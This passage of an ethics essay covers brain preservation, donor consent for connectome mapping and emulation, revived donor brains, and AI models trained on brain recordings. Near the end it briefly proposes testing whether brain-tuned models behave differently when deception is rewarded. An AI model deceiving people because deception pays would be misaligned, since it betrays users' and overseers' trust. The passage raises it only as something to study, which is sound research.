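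MIT had a share of a federal research grant to Nectome, and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's group there hoped to combine the company's chemistry with expansion microscopy. MIT ended the arrangement after reviewing the science behind Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements. It said that neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve all the molecules involved in memory, or whether anyone could ever recreate a person's consciousness.

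Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* reports the founder's account that the depositors were 30 "early supporters" of the research and that the company had promised them nothing. Nectome also asked Anders Sandberg to set up an ethics board to consider, among other things, how to make sure that customers gave informed consent. The company has since moved the procedure to after death and opened some of its work to outside checks. These changes answer part of MIT's criticism, but the doubt about memory remains.

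Song nevertheless makes stronger claims now, writing in *Less Dead* that Nectome can already show that it preserves everything a future revival would require. Her best evidence is on whether brain structure survives in pigs and rats. Neuroscientists split into two camps on whether that structure is all the information a revival needs, and the median physician put the chance at about one in four. A patient who consented because of Song's claim would not be properly informed, even if Song turned out to be right.

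The strongest defence of offering preservation anyway comes from Michael Cerullo, a psychiatrist writing for the Brain Preservation Foundation. In *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (2016), he argues that patients have a basic right to accept or refuse medical procedures, and that only serious harm to society could justify overriding it. He sees no such harm, arguing that preservation should be cheap, that emulation will become cheaper as gene sequencing did, and that preserved people can wait. He also argues that relatives who press someone to sign up will mostly do so because they believe it works, and that people can still refuse, as some refuse effective medicine today.

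Cerullo considers a case in which clinical trials on human brains have shown that the method preserves the connectome in realistic conditions, and the patient is convinced that emulation would continue their identity and consciousness. He says this patient "correctly views brain preservation as a life-saving medical procedure". "Correctly" does not follow, because a convinced patient can be wrong. Nobody has run the trials, and the $250,000 price is far above his prediction that preservation would cost no more than a minor medical procedure.

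His argument is still right that adults are entitled to spend their money on long shots, and that a dying person who understands the odds does not need a doctor's approval of their hopes. If nobody could offer preservation until it was proved to work, nobody now dying could try it, and proof might take a century. Autonomy is a good reason to let people choose preservation, but it does not give a company the right to present that choice as better than the evidence supports.

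Cerullo also says that someone who is never revived is no worse off than if they had not chosen preservation. That is true of the woman in Erlangen, who paid nothing for the storage and changed no plans for it, but not of anyone who dies earlier because of that choice or spends money on it that their family needed.

Nectome's business model makes these harms more likely. It offers no emergency service, so it earns its preservation fee only when a client arranges an assisted death. Its preservations are also transferable, and one suggested use of the discount card was to buy it for a parent or grandparent. A mother whose children have already spent $100,000 on her preservation may find it hard to say that she would rather die at home. Independent physicians have to approve the assisted death, which is a safeguard, but under Oregon's rules they judge her illness and her capacity, not whether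 she understands what she is buying. Hoodline reports ethicists' concern that linking assisted dying to a commercial service could test the intent of Oregon's law.

A clinic could remove much of this pressure without a change in the law. It could refund the full price to anyone who withdrew, including on the last day, and have someone who earned nothing from the sale explain the odds to the patient in private. It could also publish the condition of every client's brain, so that later patients would know how often the procedure had worked.

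## Consent to being scanned and copied

Storing a brain, scanning it and running the result are separate steps, and a person could sensibly agree to one and refuse the next. Some people would give brain tissue to a laboratory but not want a map of it on the internet. Others would be glad to see the map published, but appalled if somebody used it to start a program that woke up with their memories. Yet donors often sign only once, on forms that hospitals and brain banks wrote for research that could not copy anyone.

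### The patient behind H01

H01, the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons removed some of her cortex to reach the source of her seizures underneath (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024). Hospitals normally throw such tissue away. Patients at Massachusetts General Hospital "anonymously donated" it to a Harvard laboratory, according to Blakely and Januszewski's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021).

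That covers giving the tissue, but it is much less clear whether she agreed to a public map of it. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports that the surgeon took the sample more than a decade earlier and only later shared it with scientists. In June 2021 Google and Harvard put the images online, where anyone can now browse them. Blakely and Januszewski's announcement mentions neither a consent form nor an ethics board, and the methods summary in the 2024 paper describes only how the team prepared and imaged the tissue and reconstructed its cells and synapses with software.

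An ethics board very probably approved the collection. The same hospital had board-approved rules for the brain donor in *Deep learning-based localization algorithms on fluorescence human brain 3D reconstruction*, a 70-year-old woman who gave written consent before she died. But approval to collect tissue does not show that a patient expected strangers to download pictures of it.

The release has probably done her no harm. It discloses her age, sex, diagnosis and hospital, and nobody knows how to recognise a person from a cubic millimetre of cortex. The longer-term worry is that the public files may hold traces of something she once learned. Shapson-Coe and colleagues think that experience partly shapes the circuits in this region, and that comparing enough brains might reveal how circuits store what people learn. The traces would be tiny, since the sample is about a millionth of her brain,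 but she could not withdraw them now because other people have copies.

Researchers in Toronto handled this better. *An in vitro whole-cell electrophysiology dataset of human cortical neurons* describes how they asked surgical patients for written consent both to use the tissue and to share the resulting data. They also list the personal details that would accompany the data, such as the patient's age, sex and seizure history. The hospital network's research ethics board approved the work. A laboratory that wants to publish a connectome could use almost the same consent form, adding a sentence to warn that nobody can withdraw the data once it is published and that later methods may extract more from it.

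### How far a donor's consent stretches

Other consent forms are vaguer. The German patients in *Membrane potential states gate synaptic consolidation in human neocortical tissue* agreed in writing to the "scientific use" of tissue from their operations, under the supervision of several ethics committees. The youngest was three, so an adult must have signed for that patient. A man in Tours, France, whose brainstem appears in *Three-dimensional fiber orientation mapping of the human brain at micrometer resolution*, had left his body for "educational or research purposes". For *Characterizing the MRI signature of hippocampal sclerosis of aging*, researchers obtained consent from the donors during life if they could, and otherwise from the next of kin.

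Researchers already map tissue from brain banks and publish the images. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue*, imaged samples from six people and two dogs and put images in a public archive. In tissue from a 78-year-old man who had used assisted dying, they chose 50 synapses at random and traced the fibres on either side as far as they could. The human donors came through a whole-body donation organisation that operates under Oregon's health regulations. An outside ethics board examined the bank's protocols and granted it an exemption, which generally means that a project does not need full review.

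These donors gave broad consent, meaning they agreed to future research described only in general terms. Taken literally, "research purposes" would include emulation, since the first emulations will certainly be research. Broad consent also has a good practical defence, because a brain bank cannot describe every future study in advance or ask donors after they die. The Brain Donor Project, which helps Americans arrange donations, tells them that one brain can supply dozens of studies and sometimes hundreds.

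This defence works as long as the unforeseen studies resemble the ones donors had in mind. Donors can reasonably agree to unknown studies of dementia because none of them could do much harm to the donor or anyone else. An emulation could expose everything the donor remembered, including other people's secrets. It might also be able to suffer, and on some views it would be the donor. The Allen Institute's *So you want to donate your brain to science* describes Monte Strohl, who hoped his brain would help people with neurodegenerative conditions. We can't infer from this that he would have agreed to be emulated. Broad consent should therefore not count as permission to make a working copy of the donor.

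The first human emulations may well pool data from many brains, and a map like H01 could help modellers work out how human synapses behave in general. This would no more copy the woman with epilepsy than measuring her height for a national average would. Consent to publish the map seems enough for this use, provided that nobody tries to reconstruct her in particular.

### Brains that Bexorg keeps active

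Even without copying, donated brains can also be used in ways their donors probably never pictured. The founders of Bexorg, a Connecticut company, worked at Yale on a 2019 experiment that restored some cell functions in pigs' brains hours after slaughter, described in Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive*. Bexorg now does something similar with human brains. *Why This Biotech Company Is Keeping Bodiless Human Brains Alive* (Prada, 2026) reports that the company connects a donated brain to a machine that supplies oxygen and nutrients, gives it an anaesthetic, and tests drugs on it for about 24 hours before dissecting it. Bexorg has studied more than 700 brains this way, and the drug company Biohaven has used 130 of them.

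The scientific case for using human brains is strong. In *Neither alive nor dead*, the neuroscientist Pierre-Marie Lledo points to the poor record of animal models in drug testing and to pressure from governments to move away from animal experiments. An old human brain has also undergone decades of ageing, illness and medication that no laboratory animal has.

The donors gave their bodies to science, according to *experiment on live human brains*, an article in Felix, Imperial College London's student newspaper. Such general wording probably covers what Bexorg does, but the donors may not have understood that, because someone who leaves their body to science may be thinking of an anatomy class. The Brain Donor Project warns that donating a body does not mean the brain will go to neurological research, and that people must arrange this separately. A donor would surely want to know that a company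 might restart the metabolism of their brain cells and test a customer's drugs on those cells.

Donors might also want to know whether their tissue will be used to train AI. Bexorg announced in October 2025 that it was training foundation models, large AI models that a company can reuse for many tasks, on molecular data from its human brains. Such a model is very different from an emulation of a donor's brain. But a donor's tissue can still shape a commercial AI system when consent was based only on a general promise that the donation would help science.

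Felix reports that Bexorg's ethics board considers the brains unconscious because they are under anaesthetic and their neurons show very little coordinated firing. The second reason adds less to the first than it seems to, because anaesthetics themselves suppress coordinated firing. Low firing under the drug therefore tells us little about what the brains could do without it. But the board needs to show only that the brains are not conscious while the machine is running, and the two reasons together are good evidence of that. The argument would be weaker if the company reduced the anaesthetic to get more realistic data.

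The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Dignitas Cerebri* concludes that nobody can ethically agree to have their brain removed and partly revived. It compares these brains to people in deep comas, who are alive although they are not conscious. The comparison assumes that the donor is still a living patient, but a doctor has already declared the donor dead. Working cells alone do not reverse that, just as a kidney kept working on a pump does not keep its donor alive. The objection would be much stronger if the brain regained coordinated activity.

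There is little outside oversight. Blaze Media's *Disembodied human brains kept 'alive' for drug testing by controversial American startup* (2026) reports that the bioethicist Stephen Latham said of the pig experiment in 2019 that no institution oversaw such work. Bexorg works closely with ethicists, as Prada notes, but a company's own advisers cannot replace a regulator. Families and donors would have more reason to trust the board's judgement if Bexorg published the brain recordings it is based on.

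### What a copy has agreed to

An accurate emulation would wake up remembering that it signed the consent form and chose the plan it is now part of, although it did not exist when the patient made that choice.

One view is that the emulation inherits the patient's consent because it is the patient. Nobody asks a surgical patient who wakes from an anaesthetic to consent again to the operation they have had. This view depends on a disputed theory of personal identity, which anyone who thinks that people are biological organisms will reject. Even if the theory is right, the emulation could withdraw its consent, just as a patient who agreed to one operation may refuse the next and a volunteer in a drug trial may leave halfway through. The original consent could therefore justify starting the emulation, but not keeping it running after it has asked to stop.

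Inherited consent also becomes less reliable with time. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) assume that an emulation would begin as an exact replica of the person and then develop separately through its own experiences. After a subjective year in a computer, it would know far more than the patient ever did about whether such a life was worth having.

Someone who thinks the emulation is a new person can compare creating it to having a child. Nobody consents to being born, and most people do not think that parents wrong their children by failing to ask. But parents take on duties to their children, and they do wrong if they create a child whose life they know will be miserable. On this view, the patient's consent matters for the patient's privacy, but the emulation's protection comes from its creators' duties to it.

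The comparison with having a child excuses too much. Unlike a newborn, a working emulation of an adult could answer a question within its first minute. It would also remember a spouse, a house and a career, and might learn that it has lost all of them. It is unclear who its parents would be. The patient is dead, so the company that owns the computer would have sole charge of the emulation, which, unlike a child, would not become independent simply by growing up.

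The remaining view is that operators must ask the emulation as soon as it is running whether it wants to continue, and must stop if it says no. Of the three views, only this one requires consent from the emulation itself. But operators cannot ask the emulation until they have already started it. An early answer is also not very trustworthy, because a mind that has just woken without its usual body may be too frightened or confused to judge.

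Copying creates a further problem that has no counterpart in medicine. If an emulation refused, an unscrupulous operator could restore the original file and ask again, perhaps with kinder wording or in more pleasant surroundings. If each fresh start had an independent probability p of agreeing, the chance of at least one yes in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. An emulation with a 10% chance of agreeing each time would have a 90% chance of agreeing at least once in 22 attempts, and the copy that agreed would not know about any earlier refusals. Consent obtained this way is worthless, so operators would have to record every start and treat the first considered refusal as final for that file, at least until something important changed.

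It would also be necessary to define what stopping means. If the only alternative to working for a company were deletion, agreement would mean little. A confused emulation that asked to be deleted could be making an irreversible mistake. Pausing it and keeping the file would respect its refusal without destroying anybody, although it might reasonably object to being stored for ever by people it does not trust. A later request for deletion, repeated calmly to someone independent of the company, should carry much more weight than one made in the first minute.

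The third view is the best guide once the emulation is running, but it cannot replace the patient's permission. Suppose a laboratory copied a patient who had refused, and the emulation was delighted. Its delight would be a good reason not to delete it, but would not excuse the laboratory for taking a dead person's memories against their wishes.

### Who should go first

Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first person to emulate with selecting the first American astronauts. They want volunteers between 21 and 65, chosen after a training period that gives each candidate time to understand the decision and withdraw. NASA's early trainees spent about 570 hours in classrooms.

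Feygin and colleagues take other rules from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. The project barred its laboratory staff from donating because they might feel pressured, and Feygin and colleagues would exclude researchers and their families from emulation for the same reason. The project also recruited enough donors to make any one of them hard to identify, but this would not protect someone who volunteers for emulation, because the emulation would know the volunteer's name. The volunteer could attract unwanted fame, or violence from people who oppose the creation of artificial life.

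They also worry that a donor might regret the decision but be unable to reverse it, because ethical rules could forbid anyone to switch the emulation off. If the donor survives the scan, this is a real conflict. The right to withdraw normally includes having one's data destroyed, but here the data might be a person who wants to go on living. Once the emulation is running, its wish to continue should outweigh the donor's regret. Donors should be told before the scan that they cannot withdraw after that point.

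The proposed rules are almost impossible to follow when the scan is destructive. A healthy 30-year-old would have to die to take part. Oregon's assisted dying law requires a terminal illness, so the first people whose whole brains are scanned will probably be patients who died years earlier. By then nobody could train them or notice their doubts, so any understanding they had of emulation would have to come from before they were preserved.

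The personality requirements are more troubling. Feygin and colleagues suggest someone passive and averse to conflict, who values other people's welfare. Their reason is that they assume the emulation will inevitably become superintelligent, and they compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like". AI systems seem likely to reach that level long before anyone emulates a human brain, so this reason is weaker than it looked in 2018. Selecting for passivity also selects people who find it hard to refuse, so the emulation could agree to things it hated, which asking for its consent is supposed to prevent.

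### Whether a volunteer can bind a copy

A company that pays for a scan might ask the volunteer to sign a contract requiring the emulation to work for the company. This contract should not bind the emulation, whether or not it is the same person as the volunteer. If the emulation is a new person, the volunteer had no right to sign away its labour. If it is the volunteer, it has the same right to resign as any employee. Courts may make an employee who breaks a contract pay damages, but they do not generally force people to keep working. An emulation whose employer could pause, copy or slow it down at will would have no comparable way to leave.

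Secrecy is harder, because the emulation would know whatever the volunteer knew. A doctor's emulation would remember her patients' illnesses. It should keep them confidential whether or not it counts as the doctor, because anyone who learns what patients said in confidence has a duty to keep it secret. A volunteer can reasonably promise that their emulation will respect such duties, and a laboratory could decline volunteers who know dangerous secrets.

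A promise that the emulation will keep quiet about its own treatment would benefit only the operator and would silence the one witness who could report abuse.

### Instructions for a later revival

Nectome says it will ask its clients for instructions before they die. One interview would check that the client understands the plan and its risks and is mentally able to consent. In other interviews, staff would record what the client wants as technology and the world change. The client could choose to be among the first people revived or to wait until the method is well established. If emulation became possible before bodily repair, they could accept it or wait for their own body to be repaired. They could name countries their remains must never enter, and they could ask for cremation if war, tyranny or AI made the future look worse than death. They could also leave a message in case nobody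 can revive them.

These questions are sensible, and seem more detailed than any that donors to ordinary brain banks are asked. Each answer has a drawback that the interviewer ought to explain. Clients who ask to wait are relying on others to volunteer first. Those who refuse emulation may wait for ever, because people in the field think biological repair is much less likely to succeed. The interviews should also cover questions specific to software, such as how many copies may run, who may host them, and whether anyone may restart an emulation that has asked to stop.

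The instruction to cremate is the hardest to write. Let p be the chance that a revival, if it happened, would lead to a terrible life. Let G be how good a decent revival would be for the client, and B how bad a terrible one would be. On a simple comparison of expected value, cremation is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)G, or in other words when

p > G / (G + B)

Suppose a client thinks the terrible life would be ten times as bad as the decent one would be good. That client should want cremation once p, the probability of the terrible life, passes 1/11, or about 9%. If the terrible life would be only as bad as the decent one would be good, the threshold is 50%. No trustee could measure p precisely. But two clients who both write "cremate me if things look bad" may mean very different things, and if each gave a rough threshold, the trustee could see which of them is more afraid of a bad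 future than of no future.

Timing makes this worse, because trustees would have to act while the danger was still uncertain. If they waited, a government bad enough to justify cremation might well seize the bodies first. But cremating the bodies too early would destroy every chance of a good revival.

The separate non-profit that is to store the bodies would also have legal control of them. It would be the natural choice to carry out clients' instructions, but also the party most likely to break them. It might run short of money, merge with another organisation, or receive a generous offer from a laboratory that wants a well-preserved brain. It could also be tempted to cremate a client, since that would release the money set aside for storage. Clients should therefore specify where that money goes, and it should not go to whoever decides on the cremation.

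The client, being legally dead, could not complain, and might have no living relatives by the time anyone broke a promise. A better arrangement would appoint an independent representative with the right to inspect the body and go to court, and would set out how to replace that representative every few decades. The non-profit could also publish its general rules and report each year on how it had applied them. None of this can guarantee that the client's wishes will be followed for a century, and Nectome should say so in the interview where it records them.

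Even if a client's instructions can be perfectly enforced, they should not override the emulation's wishes about its own future once it is running. The client may decide whether anyone makes an emulation and on what terms, but the emulation is a better authority on its own future than a recording of the person who died.

### People who left no instructions

Most people whose brains are in storage have presumably never said anything about emulation. When someone hasn't stated their wishes, relatives usually decide, and they often know what the person believed. Next-of-kin consent works tolerably well for research on tissue because the stakes are low. For emulation, a grieving widow would have to choose between never hearing her husband again and creating someone who might be desperately unhappy, and she might also lose her inheritance if he returned. After a century, nobody who had known him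 would be alive to make the decision.

When someone has left no instructions about scanning, the cautious default is not to scan. The brain stays in storage, so a later generation can still decide to scan it. The best argument against this default comes from emergency medicine, where doctors treat unconscious strangers without waiting for consent. If emulation could save a person's life, withholding it because they never filled in a consent form would be a poor way to respect them.

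Doctors may presume consent in an emergency because nearly everyone wants to be saved and the treatment is known to save people. Neither is true of emulation. Presuming consent makes more sense for someone who paid for preservation in the hope of being revived than for someone who left their brain to dementia research. If the person hoped to be revived, a trustee could look for evidence of what kind of revival they had in mind, and proceed if emulation plainly fitted it. A brain bank should treat a research donor's silence about emulation as a refusal.

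## AI models trained on recordings of living brains

Researchers who record living people can at least ask them what they will allow. A sensible answer depends on what a model can learn from the recordings, which in turn depends on what the instruments pick up.

### What the instruments measure

fMRI locates brain activity more precisely than EEG but responds more slowly. The blood flow it tracks peaks about five seconds after the volunteer sees or hears something.

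Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is as fast as EEG and gives a sharper signal, because the skull distorts the magnetic fields from neurons' currents much less than it distorts the voltages. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’* puts these fields at around 10 femtotesla, about five billion times weaker than the Earth's field, so researchers have to record in a magnetically shielded room. Older machines keep the volunteer's head inside a fixed helmet. The newest sensors, optically pumped magnetometers, fit into a helmet that the volunteer wears.

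Electrodes on the surface of the brain avoid the skull, but normally only patients who need brain surgery have them. *Give me a sign*, a study of hand gestures in two people with epilepsy, used metal contacts 1.3 millimetres across and 3 millimetres apart, each of which picked up signals from an estimated 150,000 neurons. Newer arrays are much denser. Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 array has 1,024 electrodes on a strip of thin film, which surgeons can slide onto the brain through a slit in the skull less than a millimetre wide, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*.

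### From a recording to training data

No two brains have the same shape, and a scanner's signal drifts during a session, so researchers have to process recordings heavily before they can pool them. For TRIBE v2, the Meta model that predicts fMRI responses to films and speech, d'Ascoli and colleagues started from scans fitted to standard brain templates. They took the signal at 20,484 points on a standard cortical surface and in 8,802 small blocks deeper in the brain, so that each point or block corresponds to roughly the same place in everyone.

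Next they rescaled the signal at each point to the same average and spread, session by session, and removed slow drifts. Removing the drifts significantly lowered the model's scores, but they did it because the model could otherwise have used the drifts to score well in areas whose activity it could not really predict. Finally, they converted every recording to one reading per second, shifted it by five seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow, and cut it into 100-second windows.

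Teams that use EEG or MEG can divide the signal into much shorter segments. Brain2Qwerty, a model that turns brain activity into typed text, processes the signal in half-second windows.

What a team does with the windows depends on what it wants the model to do.

| Design | Input | Output | What training aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | pictures, sound or text | a predicted brain response | a small gap between the predicted and recorded signals |
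| Decoding model | recorded brain activity | text, speech or movement | the letters, words or movements the person actually produced |
| Brain-tuned model | speech or text that volunteers also heard or read | whatever the original AI model produces | inner representations that predict the volunteers' brain activity |

### Predicting responses to films and speech

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" and says that it draws on more than 700 volunteers. Only 25 of them supplied the main training data, 452 hours of fMRI, and four of those 25 supplied 269 of the hours, more than half the total. The four had watched the first six seasons of *Friends* and four films, including *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

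TRIBE v2 does not learn to process pictures or language from scratch. Three existing AI models first turn a film into numbers, twice a second. A language model processes each word together with the 1,024 words before it, a speech model processes the soundtrack, and a video model processes the previous four seconds of pictures. Meta's team froze all three, so the brain data never changed them. A smaller network then combines their output into a list of 1,152 numbers for each moment t, written z(t). The predicted response of person s is

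ŷₛ(t) = Wₛ z(t)

Wₛ is a table of weights belonging to that person, and z(t) is the same for everyone apart from a short code that identifies the person. Training adjusts the smaller network and the tables to reduce the average squared difference between prediction and recording. About a tenth of the time, the program swaps the personal table for a shared one, which therefore has to work reasonably well for all 25 people. Researchers use the shared table to predict the responses of people who were not in the training data.

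The clearest test recordings came from a 7-tesla scanner. On these, the model's predictions correlated with the group's average response at about 0.4, twice the figure for the median volunteer. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, but the model misses much of what an average brain does during a film.

The team also ran classic experiments on the model instead of on people. They showed it pictures for one second every eight seconds, and it predicted that faces, places, bodies and written characters would each activate the areas known to respond to them. The predicted response peaked after five seconds, as it does in people, but this is weak evidence because the team had built the delay into the model. The model had to learn the locations in training.

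An outside test gave a more mixed result. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 on the bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts from an earlier fMRI study. The model correctly predicted the direction of 11 of the 14 reported effects, mostly in visual areas. Random guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time if the effects were independent, but effects in neighbouring brain areas seldom are. Predicting an effect's direction is also much easier than predicting its size. The result suggests that the model could help researchers choose which experiments to run, but it can't replace those experiments.

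The model also has no input for touch, smell or balance, and d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer.

### Decoding typed sentences

Decoders work in the opposite direction, from brain to behaviour. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 healthy volunteers read sentences word by word on a screen, memorised them briefly and typed them while EEG or MEG sensors recorded their brain activity. The study's model, Brain2Qwerty, processes each half-second window, combines the windows across a whole sentence, and passes its guess to a language model for correction. It got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 67% with EEG, which needs no shielded room.

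Even the better score falls well short of mind reading. The model's errors suggest that it relies mainly on brain signals that move the fingers, although some of the volunteers' typing mistakes point to higher-level processes as well. The volunteers were deliberately typing sentences the experimenters gave them, and part of the accuracy comes from the language model's knowledge of which words usually go together.

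Decoders can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the brain. If researchers cut the recording at the start of each word, the spacing of the windows reveals the rhythm of the sentence, and a model can guess some of the words from that. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a check for this problem, in which researchers replaced the MEG signal with synthetic signals that kept the same windows. Brain2Qwerty's accuracy, on a measure that weights rare and common characters equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance. Its performance therefore comes from brain activity, and any new decoder should go through the same check.

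### Adjusting an AI model to match brains

Brain-tuning, the method Toneva recommends, changes the AI model, whereas TRIBE v2 leaves the AI models inside it unchanged. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) describes an experiment that used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories to tune models that process recorded speech.

They tested three families of speech model. In two of them, the tuned models matched new recordings from brain regions that handle meaning better than before, and as well as larger untuned models did. On ordinary language tasks, the models improved most in tests of meaning and could still process basic speech sounds. The researchers attribute this balance to tuning on both the auditory cortex and the regions that process language later.

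This result is the best evidence so far that brain recordings can improve an AI system. But speech models were a favourable test, because they learn mostly from sound and are weak on meaning. Language models pick up meaning from text, which is far cheaper than scanner time. To show that brain data adds something that isn't easier to get elsewhere, researchers would have to compare it with the same effort put into more text or better transcripts.

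### The data now being collected

Several projects are trying to collect much more data. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that their model's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours recorded per person, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the recording time therefore gave the same improvement, so each equal gain takes more recording than the last.

| Dataset | People | Hours | Average hours per person | Method |
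|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE v2 training set | 25 | 452 | 18 (67 for the four most recorded) | 3-tesla fMRI |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project, planned | about 100 | about 14,000 | about 140 | 7-tesla fMRI and wearable MEG |
| Precision Neuroscience atlas | 70 | more than 180 | about 2.6 | electrodes on the brain's surface |

Stanford University announced its Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that the team wants to record brain activity for five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models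 of the brain* (2026).

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will do this in an fMRI scanner and with the MEG helmet, one after the other, because fMRI is poor at timing brain activity and MEG is poor at locating it.

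The planned 140 hours per person is only about double what TRIBE v2 had from each of its four main volunteers, and Stanford will split those hours between two machines. If accuracy follows the same curve, the extra hours would bring only a limited gain, and larger gains would have to come from the stronger scanner, the richer tasks and the greater number of people.

The Stanford team goes further, proposing that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, as well as the volunteers' behaviour, will describe brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can measure, rivalling implanted electrodes. It calls this the super-resolution hypothesis. A similar approach has worked in mice, though with more detailed recordings. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings made while mice watched action films,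 that can predict how neurons will respond to new images. The obstacle in people is that many different patterns of fine activity could produce the same blurred signal. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from surgical patients.

Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, told Chan that he also wants the model to show where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. This is harder than predicting responses to a film, because recordings of undisturbed brains contain few examples of what happens when someone stimulates one. The model would have to extrapolate, and a mistake could hurt a patient.

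A separate effort has almost the same name. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a $15 million programme that Meta funds and the Paris hospital coordinates. It chose nine teams from 58 applicants. They will scan people playing interactive games, solving problems and making decisions, which should help address the complaint that TRIBE v2 models only a passive observer. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains that one of the teams will use 7-tesla fMRI to improve models of vision. The foundation promises to publish the models and all the anonymised data, whereas Stanford promises "public or controlled access" as appropriate.

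Precision Neuroscience has far fewer hours of recordings, but its electrodes sit directly on the brain. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) summarises Precision's October preprint, which combines recordings from 70 surgical patients at 12 medical centres. The 87,342 microelectrodes covered more than 100,000 locations, mostly in areas that control movement, touch, hearing and language. Neighbouring electrodes are 0.4 millimetres apart, close enough to separate the areas for adjacent fingers, which are 0.8 to 2 millimetres apart. The company has used these recordings to decode speech, facial expressions and, in real time, arm movements.

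The patients all had a condition serious enough to need an operation, such as a tumour or epilepsy, and that may have changed the activity the electrodes recorded. Two and a half hours per patient is also very little. It suits Precision, which wants a decoder that works quickly for each new patient, because the company can learn what patients have in common and then adjust the decoder to each one. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *To Advance Precision Surgery, Investigators Test New Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) describes the usual starting point for such recordings, in this case a device smaller than a postage stamp that mapped brain activity in four patients during surgery. The data is now valuable in its own right, and in April Precision Neuroscience (2026) appointed a chief AI and data officer and described neural data as a key asset.

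### Whether brain data would make AI more human

Meta says that insights from the brain could help to build better AI systems, and some safety researchers hope they could also make AI safer. Mineault and colleagues argue that brain data constrains a model more tightly than behaviour alone. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and a system that matches people only in its answers may go badly wrong in situations its training didn't cover. If its inner workings also have to match a human brain's, fewer wrong systems will fit the data.

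*Stanford CS375 Winter2026* (2026), a set of course slides, compares this to two different objects that cast the same shadow. It proposes a "NeuroAI Turing Test", in which a model's internal representations have to resemble a human brain's as closely as one brain's resemble another's. TRIBE v2 predicts the average response better than most individual scans do, but this doesn't show that it passes. A single person's scan is noisy and a model's prediction has no measurement noise, so the model can win this comparison without working much like a brain.

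The safety argument does not show that a model representing a human reaction would also share it. Most viewers recoil from a cruel scene in a film, and a model trained on their scans could learn to predict that reaction, but this would not make the model avoid cruelty in its own choices. An advertiser could use the same prediction to find the most upsetting version of a scene, although the licence for TRIBE v2 forbids commercial use. Language models already learn from text that people hate cruelty, and the text often includes people's reasons, which an fMRI scan does not show.

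Brain-tuning gets closer to what the safety argument requires because it changes the AI system itself. But tests so far have covered language and the prediction of brain responses, not honesty or concern for others. Mineault and colleagues concede that the safety value of digital twins depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. A useful experiment would tune one copy of a model on brain recordings and another on an equal amount of ordinary data about the same stories, then compare how they behave when deception is rewarded.

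Neuroscientists also disagree about whether these models explain anything. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. On 11 November *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, whose "digital sphinx" had cast doubt on the Eon fly. They argued over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body.

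The case for such models starts with their ability to generalise. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that a single model can learn from different animals, related brain areas and similar tasks. If so, brains must share some underlying structure that the model has learned. But knowing that this structure exists is different from being able to describe it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* argues that explaining means compressing data into something people can apply to new problems. Its example is a simple model of decision-making that came from experiments on perception and later accounted for the firing of single neurons. AI models haven't yet produced anything comparable.

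The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick put the objection more bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." This is too strong, because researchers can open an artificial network, switch off parts of it and rerun the same experiment thousands of times, which they can't do with a person. Toneva's group discovered in this way that text-only models were relying on word length. Still, the high score on its own had been misleading until they took the model apart.

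The dispute matters for attempts to pass on human values to AI, because researchers who don't know which features of the brain produce good judgement can't check whether a tuned model has acquired them or has found another shortcut like word length. Brain recordings are already useful for studying perception and may restore speech to people who have lost it. Using them to build human-like AI has produced modest gains in language processing, but the claim that this can pass on human values remains untested.

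### An average brain and a particular one

Even a perfect version of TRIBE v2 would not be a copy of anyone, because its shared table describes a typical response, which may not match any volunteer's. The model would also predict the same response to a film on the first viewing and on the fifth.

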